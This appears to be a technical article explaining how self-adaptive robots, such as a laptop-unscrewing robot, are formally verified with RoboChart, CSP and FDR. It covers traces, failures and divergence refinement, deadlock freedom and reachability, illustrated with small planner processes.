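# Formal verification of self-adaptive autonomous robots: refinement, reachability, deadlock freedom and timed requirements

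## Self-adaptive robots and the models used to check them

A self-adaptive robot runs software that changes its own plan, parameters or structure during operation, in response to changes in the robot or its surroundings. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows, whereas a test covers only the case somebody tried. Verifying a self-adaptive robot is difficult because the engineer has to reason about software that will later alter itself.

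One example is a robot that the Danish Technological Institute is developing to remove laptop screens for refurbishment. It uses a UR10e arm, Intel RealSense cameras and image-recognition models that find the screws (*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, 2026). According to *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025), such a robot has to unsnap the casing, remove small screws one by one, whatever their type or tightness and even if their heads are damaged, and peel away tiny pieces of tape to free the screen cable. Eventually the camera will show a screw that the current plan does not cover. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) modelled an unscrewing robot that responds to a new type of screw by replanning as it works.

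Some properties of the planner look provable before the odd screw turns up, for instance that the software can get as far as making a plan, or that it cannot deadlock on the way. Yan and colleagues checked four requirements of roughly this sort. Presumably nobody can prove in advance that the new plan will loosen the screw, since that depends on the screw. Trials on a hundred laptops would also tell the builders a good deal, but the hundred-and-first may be the one with the odd screw. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and judged testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

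### The managing system

Engineers usually split the software of a self-adaptive robot into a managed system, which does the robot's task, such as finding screws and turning the screwdriver, and a managing system, which watches the managed system and changes it. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the managed system as dealing with what the user wants done in the world, and the managing system as dealing with how the managed system does it. A robot adapts in this sense when something changes its program's settings, plan or structure. Steering round a chair does not count if it is part of the robot's ordinary program.

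The standard design for a managing system comes from corporate computing. In October 2001 IBM released a manifesto in which it warned that software of tens of millions of lines was becoming too complex for people to install, configure and tune. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) described IBM's answer, which was to attach an "autonomic manager" to each "managed element", such as a printer, a database or a whole application service. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Their diagram of the manager has four boxes, Monitor, Analyze, Plan and Execute, arranged around a fifth, Knowledge. The design is now called the MAPE-K loop, after their initials.

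The loop starts with Monitor, which gathers data about the managed system and its surroundings, including camera images in the case of the unscrewing robot. IBM (2004) added that Monitor also organises the raw data into situations that need analysis. Analyse then determines whether anything has to change, and Plan works out what the change should be. In a drone example from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Analyse detects that the drone is running low on energy and determines that it must adapt. Plan then produces the remedy, which is to abandon the mission and land. Execute sends the resulting commands to the managed system, and the cycle starts again.

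Knowledge is a shared store that the steps read and write, so it has no fixed position in their sequence. In the model by Yan and colleagues, Knowledge holds the latest camera image and supplies it on request. A recent extension, MAPLE-K, inserts a Legitimate step that checks a plan before the robot acts on it.

Adaptations range from changing one parameter to changing the structure of the software. *ROSA* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater vehicle that searches for a pipeline, then follows and inspects it. When the water turns murky, the vehicle changes one parameter, its search altitude, and the software stays the same. When the battery suddenly drops to a critical level, the vehicle changes its plan, abandoning the search or inspection to recharge. A structural change switches software components on or off, or swaps them. For example, a robot that finds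 its position by camera cannot do so in the dark, but it may be able to switch to a component that uses lidar, a laser range sensor.

These changes can depend on one another. A robot whose battery runs down while it is navigating may need a configuration that draws less power, a detour to the charger, and a route that suits the new configuration. Rezende Silva and colleagues compared nine earlier frameworks for robot adaptation and found that only two allowed both the task to trigger a change of architecture and the state of the architecture to trigger a change of task.

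The difficulty of verification depends a good deal on how deep the adaptation goes. If only a parameter changes, an engineer can try to check the same model for every value the parameter may take. A new plan is harder to check because the planner produces it only during operation. A change of structure is probably the hardest case, since it alters which components run together and therefore the system being analysed. The unscrewing robot falls in the middle because it uses a fixed planner to produce new plans.

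Kephart and Chess expected self-managing software to be particularly hard to verify in large systems, because its builders could not easily anticipate its environment. The systems they imagined could revert to the old version when an upgrade failed its tests, but a robot that has stripped the head of a screw cannot repair it by reverting its software. Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025) make the more general point in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* that adaptation in other software is largely confined to computation, while a robot acts on physical things and has a body that may itself change. They list the verification of adaptive behaviour under uncertainty among the open challenges.

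### State machines and RoboChart

Formal verification proves properties of a model of the robot, not of the robot itself. For control software, the usual model is a state machine. It consists of states, in which the software can remain, and transitions, which take it from one state to another. An event, such as a signal from a sensor, may trigger a transition. A transition may also have a guard, a condition on variables or clocks that must hold before the software can take it. Actions are what the software does as it runs, for instance when it enters a state.

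Yan and colleagues illustrate their method with a chemical detector, a small trolley that carries an artificial nose and a flag. When it detects a dangerous gas at high intensity, it drops the flag and stops. The state machine for its movement starts in the Waiting state, in which the trolley moves at random. When another part of the software identifies a gas, a *turn* event takes the machine to the Going state. If an obstacle appears in this state, the machine resets a clock and enters Avoiding, whose entry action reads the odometer and changes the trolley's direction.

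If the trolley runs into another obstacle on its next attempt, the machine reads the odometer again. A guard then checks whether at least a set period has passed since the first obstacle and the trolley has covered no more than a set distance. If both conditions hold, the trolley counts as stuck, and the machine enters a state called GettingOut, in which a short random walk may free it. Otherwise the machine returns to Avoiding. Many robot builders sketch such behaviour on a whiteboard, but an informal sketch often leaves details open, such as where the machine starts or what happens when two transitions are possible at once.

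RoboChart is a state-machine language for robot control software in which every well-formed diagram has an exact mathematical meaning. It resembles UML, a common diagram notation for software design, but adds clocks and deadlines. It omits some UML features, such as transitions that cross levels of nested states, so that the meaning of a whole model follows from the meanings of its parts.

A RoboChart model has layers:

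- The robotic platform stands for the hardware. It lists only what the software can use: variables, operations such as *move*, and events such as *obstacle*. How a sensor recognises an obstacle does not appear.
- A controller contains one or more state machines, which run in parallel and can exchange events. Baxter, van Acker and colleagues, in *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, note that a neural network can also define a controller.
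- A state machine describes one thread of behaviour, like the trolley's movement.

A module connects a platform to its controllers and so marks the boundary of the software. In the unscrewing robot, the Adaptation controller contains the main loop, with six state machines for its components. One of these, the planner, has a key state called MakePlan, where it creates a plan to deal with what the analysis found.

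### Processes, events and traces

RoboTool, the software that supports RoboChart, translates these diagrams into CSP. The letters stand for Communicating Sequential Processes, and CSP is a process algebra: a notation that describes concurrent behaviour by the events in which processes engage. An event is an instantaneous interaction that cannot be half done. A process is a pattern of such events. A planner stripped to the bone might look like this:

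`PLAN = anomaly → plan → PLAN`

The process PLAN performs the event *anomaly*, then *plan*, then starts again. A trace is a finite sequence of visible events that a process can perform. ⟨anomaly, plan, anomaly⟩ is a trace of PLAN, and so is the empty sequence, since the process may not have done anything yet. ⟨plan⟩ is not a trace, because PLAN cannot perform *plan* before *anomaly*.

Parallel composition runs processes side by side and requires them to perform certain events together. Take a second process that carries plans out:

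`EXECUTE = plan → act → EXECUTE`

If PLAN and EXECUTE must share the event *plan*, neither can perform it until both are ready. They perform all other events independently. Hiding turns chosen events into internal steps that an observer cannot see. If *plan* is hidden, only *anomaly* and *act* remain visible.

Even this toy model has behaviour that is not obvious from its two lines. After the first anomaly, PLAN hands over a plan and is free again, so a second anomaly can occur before the robot has acted on the first. This makes ⟨anomaly, anomaly, act⟩ a trace. However, ⟨anomaly, anomaly, anomaly⟩ is not a trace, because after the second anomaly PLAN has a second plan ready while EXECUTE is still busy with the first, and PLAN cannot take in anything more until it has handed the second plan over. A designer must decide whether the robot should register a new anomaly while it is handling an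 old one. This can happen in the version of the loop that Baxter and colleagues describe in most detail, where the components run in parallel. They also offer a sequential version, which is simpler to reason about.

The translation from RoboChart works in much the same way, with far more events. Each state machine becomes a process. A controller becomes the parallel composition of its machines and a process that holds the shared variables, and a module becomes the composition of its controllers. Hiding removes the internal bookkeeping and leaves visible only the software's interactions with the platform, such as sensor events, calls to operations and updates to the platform's variables. Requirements about the robot therefore have to be expressed as requirements about these interactions.

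### Never, eventually and in time

Under a safety requirement, something bad must never happen. For the unscrewing robot, one such requirement could be that the driver never turns while the software has no screw located. A single finite trace can refute a safety requirement, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

A liveness requirement is that something good must eventually happen. Yan and colleagues give the example that whenever the chemical detector becomes stuck, it eventually resumes normal movement. No finite trace can show a violation, because the detector might still recover after the trace ends. One has to show that the detector can stay stuck forever. Liveness is also weak in practice, because it sets no time limit and a robot that recovers after ten years satisfies it.

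Requirements therefore include deadlines. Another of the detector's requirements is that it records an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting it. Like a liveness property, this requires something good to happen, but a finite record that includes the passage of time can show a violation. For example, the requirement is violated if an obstacle is detected and two time units then pass with no odometer reading. The modeller chooses the length of a time unit, which might be a millisecond or a second.

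The English wording of a requirement does not always show which of these it is. "If a dangerous gas is detected, the robot shall flag to report the detection" seems to guarantee that the robot will drop a flag. Yan and colleagues treat it as an untimed safety requirement and check it by comparing traces. Their formal version says that once the signal for dangerous gas has arrived, no visible events except further such signals may occur until the robot drops the flag. This usefully restricts the order of events, but a robot that received the signal and then did nothing would also satisfy it, because doing nothing adds no event to the trace. Anyone relying on the result therefore needs to read the formula as well as the English sentence.

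### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking is an exhaustive search of a model's states by computer. The model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it has covered every reachable state or found a violation. If it finds a violation, it can usually produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the fault, which is often the most useful result for an engineer. PLAN and EXECUTE together have four joint states, so a person could check them on paper. RoboTool calls the model checker FDR for CSP models and PRISM for probabilistic models.

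The method needs little human effort once the model and the requirement exist, but the number of states grows fast. Two processes with ten states each may have a hundred states between them, and ten such processes may have ten billion. Variables multiply the count further. Yan and colleagues also modelled a mail-delivery robot whose RoboChart diagrams had only 8 states and 11 transitions. The PRISM model had 643,972 states, because each combination of the robot's position, its battery level and its current state in the diagrams counts separately. This growth, called the state explosion problem, is the main practical limit on model checking. This kind of search cannot handle a variable that ranges over all the real numbers unless somebody first replaces it with a finite approximation.

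In theorem proving, an engineer or a proof-search program constructs a logical argument that the requirement follows from the model's definition, and a proof assistant checks each step. In Isabelle/HOL, the most important proof assistant for RoboChart, a small trusted kernel does the checking, so an error in the search for a proof cannot produce a false theorem. The argument need not examine states one at a time. In the toy example, PLAN never performs *plan* more often than *anomaly*, and EXECUTE never performs *act* more often than *plan*, so the number of actions never exceeds the number of anomalies. The same reasoning works if a queue of unlimited length sits between the two processes, even though the number of states is then infinite and exhaustive search would never finish.

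This generality can be very useful. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) cites a proof about the dining philosophers, a textbook puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share forks and may all end up waiting for one another. The proof establishes that a suitable arrangement avoids this for any number of philosophers from two upwards, whereas a model checker would have to check each number separately. Proofs of this kind usually take labour and expertise, because somebody may have to find the key intermediate facts. Automatic tools now find many of them unaided, but when a tool fails, the engineer may not know at once whether the requirement is false or the proof is just hard to find.

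The two methods complement each other. In one case study, Yan and colleagues used Isabelle to check a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle because FDR could not directly check the monitor's model, which has real-number parameters.

### What "verified" refers to

Whichever method is used, the result applies to a model under stated assumptions. Some assumptions are numerical: Yan and colleagues checked the mail robot with a battery capacity of 20 units and a charging step of 4, and a robot with a different battery would need a new check. Others concern the hardware. In a RoboChart model, the event *obstacle* either happens or does not happen, and the model does not include sensor errors such as failing to detect a glass door.

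The program that eventually runs may also differ from the model. Baxter and colleagues note that developers often plan their software around MAPE-K and then write code in which the pattern no longer appears, so a property of the design has no clear counterpart in the program. They therefore generate the skeleton of the code from the model, which helps with structure but does not determine how the hardware behaves. When they tried their own adaptive software on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, the driver for its laser sensor deviated from the published specification, and the software had difficulty telling a blocked sensor from an object out of range. A proof that assumed the specification would have relied on a false assumption about that robot, even if its reasoning was correct.

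The unscrewing robot's model has a MakePlan state. Proving that the software can enter this state doesn't require knowing how the planning code works or which screws exist, so the proof doesn't show whether the resulting plan would suit the screw.

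## What refinement, reachability, deadlock freedom and divergence freedom each guarantee

The planner inside the unscrewing robot is too large to analyse by hand, but three lines of CSP describe a small one with the same basic cycle:

`WAIT = anomaly → MAKE`

`MAKE = plan → CHECK`

`CHECK = accepted → WAIT □ rejected → MAKE`

In WAIT, the planner does nothing until it receives an anomaly, such as an unfamiliar screw. In MAKE, it produces a plan, and in CHECK, it waits for a verdict from a separate checker. The symbol □ stands for external choice, which means that the process's environment, here the checker, determines which of the two events occurs. The planner returns to WAIT if the plan is accepted and to MAKE if it is rejected, with no limit on the number of attempts.

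Roscoe (1997), in *The Theory and Practice of Concurrency*, gives rules for working out the traces of any CSP process from its definition. A process *a* → P has the empty trace, plus every trace of P with *a* in front. A choice has the traces of both its branches. For the planner, the rules give three equations, in which ⌢ joins two sequences:

`traces(WAIT) = {⟨⟩} ∪ {⟨anomaly⟩⌢s | s ∈ traces(MAKE)}`

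`traces(MAKE) = {⟨⟩} ∪ {⟨plan⟩⌢s | s ∈ traces(CHECK)}`

`traces(CHECK) = {⟨⟩} ∪ {⟨accepted⟩⌢s | s ∈ traces(WAIT)} ∪ {⟨rejected⟩⌢s | s ∈ traces(MAKE)}`

The equations refer to one another in a circle, so CSP takes the smallest sets that satisfy all three. The traces of WAIT with up to four events are:

- ⟨⟩
- ⟨anomaly⟩
- ⟨anomaly, plan⟩
- ⟨anomaly, plan, accepted⟩ and ⟨anomaly, plan, rejected⟩
- ⟨anomaly, plan, accepted, anomaly⟩ and ⟨anomaly, plan, rejected, plan⟩

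The full list is infinite, although the planner has only three states.

### Traces refinement

Suppose the builders require plans and verdicts to alternate: no verdict without a new plan, and no second plan before the first has its verdict. Every trace must then satisfy

`verdicts ≤ plans ≤ verdicts + 1`

where *verdicts* counts acceptances and rejections together. A process can express the same requirement:

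`TURN = anomaly → TURN □ plan → DUE`

`DUE = anomaly → DUE □ accepted → TURN □ rejected → TURN`

TURN allows a plan but no verdict, and DUE allows a verdict but no further plan. Both allow anomalies at any time, because the requirement does not concern them. Using a process as a specification takes some getting used to, and Roscoe regards this as perhaps the main hurdle for newcomers. It loses nothing for requirements of this kind. As long as at least one process satisfies a given condition on traces, there is a specification process that has every trace such a process could have. Checking the condition then amounts to comparing two sets of traces:

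`Spec ⊑T Impl  means  traces(Impl) ⊆ traces(Spec)`

This is traces refinement. The implementation may do less than the specification allows, but never more.

FDR compares the infinite sets indirectly. According to *Refinement Checking*, a chapter of Cocotec's manual for the current version of FDR, the tool turns both processes into graphs of states and explores pairs of one specification state and one implementation state. For each pair, it checks that the specification allows every event the implementation can perform next. The search here starts at (TURN, WAIT). The event *anomaly* leads to (TURN, MAKE), and *plan* then leads to (DUE, CHECK). From (DUE, CHECK), *accepted* leads back to the first pair and *rejected* to the second. No other pairs are reachable, so checking these three establishes the requirement for traces of every length.

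Suppose a programmer adds a shortcut that lets the planner accept an old plan straight after an anomaly. In the pair (TURN, MAKE), the implementation can then perform *accepted*, which TURN does not allow. FDR reports the trace ⟨anomaly, accepted⟩ as a counterexample. It explores the pairs in order of their distance from the start, so no shorter route leads to a violation.

STOP, the process that does nothing, also passes the check. Its only trace is the empty one, which every process has, so STOP refines both TURN and WAIT. Roscoe concludes more generally that STOP satisfies every trace requirement that any process can satisfy. A chemical detector that does nothing would therefore satisfy the flag requirement, so a traces check can't show that a robot works. Yan and colleagues treat reachability, deadlock freedom and divergence freedom as separate assertions.

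### Stable failures and deadlock freedom

Traces also cannot show who makes a choice. Consider a variant of CHECK in which the planner itself settles which verdict it will listen for:

`CHECK2 = (accepted → WAIT) ⊓ (rejected → MAKE)`

The symbol ⊓ stands for internal choice, which the environment cannot influence. A real program might behave like this if a race between two threads determined which message it waited for. CHECK and CHECK2 have the same traces because each can perform either event. But CHECK responds to whichever verdict arrives, whereas CHECK2 may be waiting only for *accepted* when the checker tries to reject the plan.

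CSP tells them apart by recording what a process can refuse. A state is stable if the process can take no internal step from it. A stable failure is a pair (s, X) where the process can perform the trace s and then reach a stable state in which it refuses every event in the set X, however long its environment offers them. After ⟨anomaly, plan⟩, the original planner can refuse {anomaly, plan} but neither accepted nor rejected. With CHECK2, it can refuse {anomaly, plan, accepted} or {anomaly, plan, rejected}, depending on the internal choice, but never Σ, the set of all four of the planner's events.

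Stable-failures refinement compares these pairs as well as the traces:

`Spec ⊑F Impl  means  traces(Impl) ⊆ traces(Spec) and failures(Impl) ⊆ failures(Spec)`

STOP no longer refines WAIT, because STOP refuses *anomaly* at the start, which WAIT never does. The variant with CHECK2 also fails, and FDR's counterexample is the trace ⟨anomaly, plan⟩ together with a verdict that the variant refuses.

A process that never terminates is in deadlock when it refuses the whole of Σ, since it can then do nothing at all. A process that has finished its work also does nothing more, and nobody wants to call that a deadlock. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL*, therefore define deadlock freedom as refinement of the following process, in which SKIP means successful termination:

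`DF = (⊓ a∈Σ · a → DF) ⊓ SKIP`

At each step, DF internally chooses either to perform some event from Σ or to terminate. It can perform events in any order, so the check restricts refusals but not which events occur. DF may refuse any particular event, since it may have chosen another, but it cannot refuse every event unless it has terminated. An implementation that refines DF can therefore always do something until it terminates. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues also developed an equivalent coinductive form that is better suited to automating machine-checked proofs.

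The three-state planner passes, because each of its states has at least one event. This guarantees less than the name suggests. For example:

- A process that is ready to perform an event may wait for it for ever. If the checker has crashed, the planner remains in CHECK, ready for a verdict that never comes. A check of the planner alone finds no deadlock there.
- SKIP passes, so a controller that terminates as soon as it starts counts as deadlock-free. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues point out that the usual definition in CSP excludes termination. Robot models need the more tolerant version because their state machines can have final states, but then somebody has to check that the software terminates only when it should.
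- One busy component can mask a stuck one. Suppose the robot's software also contains a component that does nothing but send a regular status signal. The software as a whole can always send another signal, so it passes even if the planner has stopped for good.

### Divergence

Nobody outside the planner may care how many plans it discards. An engineer who wants to see only anomalies and accepted plans can hide the other two events, which CSP writes as

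`WAIT \ {plan, rejected}`

The hidden events still occur, but as internal steps. After an anomaly, the planner can therefore diverge, making plans and having them rejected forever without any visible event. The original WAIT contains the same loop but does not diverge, because the loop's events are visible. Hiding *plan* alone would not cause divergence either, because every second step would remain visible. RoboChart models can diverge in this way because their translation into CSP hides the internal communication between components.

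If the robot diverged, it would look deadlocked from outside, with its arm hovering over the screw, while its processor stayed busy. Roscoe considers a diverging process arguably more useless than STOP, because an observer cannot recognise its condition by a lack of internal activity.

The stable failures model misses divergence entirely. It records refusals only in stable states, and the planner with hidden events has no stable state between an anomaly and the accepted plan. In MAKE it can always take the hidden step *plan*, and in CHECK it can always take the hidden step *rejected*. It therefore has no refusals there to record, and it passes a check against this apparently strict specification:

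`ALT = anomaly → accepted → ALT`

ALT requires the planner to be ready to perform *accepted* after every anomaly, yet a planner that may replan forever satisfies it. The result is still useful because it shows that the planner meets this requirement unless it diverges. Roscoe uses this kind of two-stage argument for a communication protocol over a line that can lose any number of messages. He first shows that the protocol behaves correctly unless it diverges, then rules out divergence by limiting the line's faults.

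The extreme case is div, the process that only takes internal steps, forever. Its only trace is the empty one, which every process has, and its set of stable failures is empty, which makes it a subset of any process's stable failures. So div refines every process in this model, including DF, and passes a stable-failures check for deadlock freedom. This is correct in the sense that div never comes to rest, but a planner that behaved this way would never produce a plan.

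The failures-divergences model closes the gap by recording divergences as well. The set divergences(P) contains every trace after which P can take internal steps for ever, together with all extensions of those traces. The model also treats a process as able to refuse anything once it can diverge:

`failures⊥(P) = failures(P) ∪ {(s, X) | s ∈ divergences(P)}`

`Spec ⊑FD Impl  means  failures⊥(Impl) ⊆ failures⊥(Spec) and divergences(Impl) ⊆ divergences(Spec)`

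Under this form of refinement, div fails the check against DF because DF never diverges, and the planner with hidden events fails against ALT for the same reason. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues define "deadlock-free" using this refinement, so their term also rules out divergence. Divergence freedom on its own means that divergences(P) is empty, which is true of STOP because it takes no steps of any kind.

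The model records no detail after a possible divergence. In the planner with hidden events, every trace that begins with *anomaly* counts as a divergence, so the model represents this planner in the same way as one that certainly diverges after receiving an anomaly, and the accepted plans are lost. Roscoe defends this choice by arguing that tracking behaviour past a possible divergence is very difficult and hardly worth the effort, since nobody can rely on the process by then.

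In the stable failures model div refines everything, but in the failures-divergences model everything refines div. Under the latter, a specification that can diverge places no constraints on behaviour from that point on, so an implementation that deadlocks there or performs forbidden events will pass. Checking the specification for divergence is therefore worthwhile before trusting a result that depends on it.

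The planner is easy to repair. If it calls a person over with a visible event *help* after the third rejection, at most six hidden steps can occur between consecutive visible events. A limit in seconds instead of attempts would need a timed model. CSP has no probabilities, so without some limit FDR will report the divergence however unlikely it is, even if the checker accepts nine plans out of ten.

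The main reason not to always use the failures-divergences model is that checking it takes more computation. FS(E)L's *Choice of Model*, a page in the manual for an earlier version of FDR, recommends the simplest model that contains enough detail: traces for safety, failures for deadlock freedom, and failures-divergences for livelock freedom, which is another name for divergence freedom. Roscoe describes a common compromise, which is to establish divergence freedom separately and then run the stable-failures check, which takes less computation. Stable-failures and failures-divergences refinement agree for processes that never diverge. RoboTool users need not set up the basic checks themselves, because the tool automatically generates checks for deadlock, livelock and nondeterminism as a first test of whether the model makes sense, as Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues describe in *RoboStar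 technology*.

### Reachability

The properties so far concern every execution, whereas reachability requires only that at least one execution enters a given state. This modest requirement is important for a self-adaptive robot because adaptation software that can never reach its planning state is dead code.

Refinement can't express "at least one" directly. The usual trick is to claim the opposite and hope that the check fails. To find out whether the planner can reach MAKE, one adds a marker event on entry to that state:

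`MAKE = making → plan → CHECK`

The specification is RUN(Σ), a process that always offers the four original events but never *making*. The assertion

`RUN(Σ) ⊑T WAIT`

claims that the planner never enters MAKE. FDR finds it false and returns the counterexample ⟨anomaly, making⟩, which is a path to the state. As with any counterexample, no other path is shorter. There may be several equally short ones, and Cocotec warns that FDR may then return different paths on different runs if it uses more than one processor core. If the check passes instead, FDR has searched every execution and MAKE is unreachable. A reader of the raw output has to remember that "failed" is the good news here.

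The path shows that MAKE is reachable in one case, but not that every anomaly leads to it. A planner that handled only its first anomaly would have the same path.

Refinement can also destroy reachability, because it allows an implementation to do less. Suppose a faulty camera component never signals an anomaly. The planner needs that component to take part in the event *anomaly*, so the combination can do nothing and behaves like STOP. It is a traces refinement of WAIT, so it satisfies every trace requirement that WAIT satisfied, including the safety properties. However, it can no longer reach MAKE, so the robot cannot adapt.

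Stronger forms of refinement help only in part. WAIT is deterministic: it never diverges, and after any given trace it never has the option of both accepting and refusing the same event. Roscoe proves that a deterministic process has no failures-divergences refinement except itself, so MAKE would survive such a refinement of WAIT. Early designs, however, usually leave some decisions open. Take a design that may either respond to an anomaly or go on waiting:

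`LOOSE = anomaly → (MAKE ⊓ LOOSE)`

One programmer might implement it as

`IGNORE = anomaly → IGNORE`

IGNORE registers each anomaly and does nothing about it. LOOSE can do the same by always choosing to keep waiting, so IGNORE refines it even in the failures-divergences model. IGNORE is free of deadlock and divergence, but it can never reach MAKE. The builders therefore have to repeat the reachability check after each refinement, even if they have proved the refinement correct.

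### Putting components together

A team that has checked the planner and the checker separately might expect the two to work together. Take a planner whose author forgot about rejection, and a checker that rejects everything:

`NARROW = anomaly → plan → accepted → NARROW`

`NO = plan → rejected → NO`

NARROW and NO are each deadlock-free alone, since each can repeat its loop forever. But they can deadlock when they run in parallel and share the events *plan*, *accepted* and *rejected*. After ⟨anomaly, plan⟩, NARROW is ready only for *accepted* and NO only for *rejected*. Either process can block a shared event, so the combination refuses whatever either of them refuses. NARROW refuses {anomaly, plan, rejected}, and NO refuses {plan, accepted}. Together they refuse all of Σ, so the combination deadlocks.

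NARROW is also a traces refinement of WAIT, because it performs only sequences of events that WAIT allows. If a programmer replaced the original planner with NARROW, a traces check would pass. A stable-failures check would fail, because after ⟨anomaly, plan⟩ NARROW can refuse *rejected* and WAIT cannot.

The original planner avoids this deadlock because it is ready for either verdict. When paired with NO, however, it keeps making plans that NO rejects, so the pair is deadlock-free but never performs *accepted*. If an engineer hides *plan* and *rejected* as internal communication, the pair diverges after the first anomaly, although neither component diverges alone.

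Refinement carries over from components to systems, a property Roscoe calls monotonicity. If Q refines P, then a system containing Q refines the same system with P in its place. Refinement is also transitive, so a chain of refinements amounts to one refinement from the first process to the last. To replace P with Q, an engineer can therefore prove that the system with P meets its specification and that Q refines P. These proofs guarantee that the system with Q also meets the specification, without a new search of its states. Both proofs must use a model that suits the property, so proofs of deadlock freedom need one that records failures. This method does not work for reachability, because refinement does not preserve it.

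Deadlock freedom has no such general rule, but under certain conditions local checks are enough. *Deadlock Analysis in Networks of Communicating Processes* (Brookes and Roscoe, 1989) introduced several such conditions. Suppose every component is deadlock-free alone but the system as a whole is stuck. Each component must then be waiting for another. Because the number of components is finite, following the chain must eventually lead back to a component already visited, so every deadlock of this kind contains a circle of waiting components. With NARROW and NO, the circle has two components.

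A network without circular connections can therefore deadlock only if two neighbours wait for each other. Roscoe turns this into a rule for tree-shaped networks. With it, an engineer can check each component and each neighbouring pair without building the whole system. The rule assumes that no component terminates, that the connections stay fixed and that at most two components share any event. It doesn't fit a MAPE-K loop well, because the loop's connections form a ring through the managed system. Roscoe has further rules for networks with rings, but none of his rules recognises every deadlock-free system. When they fail, the remaining option is to search the states of the full system.

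The assumption of fixed connections matters for robots that change their own structure. In the dining philosophers puzzle, a butler can prevent deadlock by never letting all five philosophers sit down at once, but without the butler the system can deadlock again. A robot that switches off a component to save power could also deadlock if the other components relied on that one to prevent it. Roscoe's rules for whole networks guarantee that every part of the network is also free of deadlock, a stronger property he calls hereditary deadlock freedom. This seems the better target for a system that may lose components during operation, although it does not cover new components or connections.

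Shared variables can also invalidate a result about a single component. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues give the example of a state machine that stops if a variable equals 1 and moves on if it equals −1. The machine is deadlock-free as long as the variable has one of these values. If another component writes 0, neither transition can occur and the machine deadlocks. Their proofs about individual machines therefore depend on explicit assumptions about the shared variables, and proving a claim about the whole system also requires checking that the assumptions of all its components are consistent.

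For one process, the four properties compare as follows:

| Property | Model needed | What passes wrongly if it is checked alone | Does refinement preserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces refinement (safety) | Traces | STOP, which does nothing; div, which only takes internal steps | Yes, but failures-divergences refinement does so only if the original never diverges |
| Reachability of a state | Traces, with a check that is meant to fail | A planner that reaches the state once and ignores every later anomaly | No, not under any of the three forms |
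| Deadlock freedom | Stable failures plus a divergence check, or failures-divergences | div, if the check uses stable failures only; in either model, a stuck planner beside a component that keeps sending signals | Not under traces refinement; yes under stable-failures refinement, though the result may diverge; yes under failures-divergences refinement if the original never diverges |
| Divergence freedom | Failures-divergences | STOP | Only under failures-divergences refinement |

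## Describing a robot that changes its own behaviour in a model fixed beforehand

All four of these properties belong to a process that is already defined. FDR works out the states of the process from its definition, which cannot change during the search. This suits most software, but the unscrewing robot responds to an unfamiliar screw with a plan that did not exist when its engineers ran their checks. CSP has no direct remedy because it cannot create new processes or events during execution, a known limitation that Borda, Pasquale and colleagues (2018) note in *Compositional Verification of Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*.

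A fixed model can describe changing behaviour if it fixes the range of possible changes and leaves open which one occurs. An engineer can list the adaptations, bound them, or leave their content out of the model. Many models mix these approaches, and each approach relies on an assumption that somebody has to check by other means.

### Listing, bounding or leaving out the plan

Listing the configurations works well when the robot switches between known alternatives. If a robot can find its position by camera or by lidar, the model contains both components and an event that swaps them. The checker then covers every order of swaps, including some that a tester might never try, such as swapping back and forth during a turn. This assumes that the list is complete. The list can also get long, since five components with three versions each give 243 configurations.

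A planner that composes its own plans needs something looser. Suppose *Plans* is the set of every plan the robot could produce, say any combination of four screwdriver bits and ten torque settings. The engineer can replace the whole planner with an arbitrary choice from this set:

`ANY = anomaly → (⊓ p∈Plans · plan.p → ANY)`

The event *plan.p* hands over the plan p. Because the choice is internal, the rest of the software has to handle any of the forty plans after any anomaly. A real planner refines ANY if it responds to each anomaly with one plan from the set and then waits for the next anomaly. By monotonicity, every refinement result for the robot with ANY then also holds for the robot with the real planner. The planner may be a neural network, and it may learn, since ANY allows it to choose different plans for the same screw at different times. But someone still has to show that it always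 produces a plan and that the plan is in the set.

Göthel, Klös and Bartels, in *Modular Design and Verification of Distributed Adaptive Real-Time Systems Based on Refinements*, give a rule for making this kind of replacement in an existing model. They call it control abstraction. Where the detailed model tests conditions to select its next event, the abstract model chooses internally:

`(g & a → P) □ (h & b → Q)   becomes   (a → P) ⊓ (b → Q)`

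Here g and h are guards. The replacement is safe only if at least one guard is true whenever the process reaches this point. If both were false, the detailed model would deadlock there but the abstract one would not, so checking the abstract model would miss the deadlock.

Arbitrary choice among the plans can cause false alarms. The forty plans include some that no sensible planner would select, such as the highest torque for the smallest screw. If the check fails because of such a plan, the engineer has to narrow the set and may not know by how much.

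In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automatically computed the loosest sufficient bound, though for perception rather than planning. Their example uses a neural network called TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway from camera images, and a controller that steers by these estimates. With perfect estimates, the model showed no errors. They then let the estimates take any value and computed which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of the line's direction. Their coarsest model had 99 states and produced an assumption about the network with 7 states. The finest had 92,709 states and produced an assumption with 301 states, in about 82 seconds on a laptop.

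Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption. Instead, they estimated its error rates from 11,108 images and found that the probability of a violation approached 1 as runs got longer. After a violation, the proof no longer guarantees that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, although it may still do so. If the network will eventually violate the assumption, the assumption is useful mainly when a monitor checks for violations during operation, as they propose.

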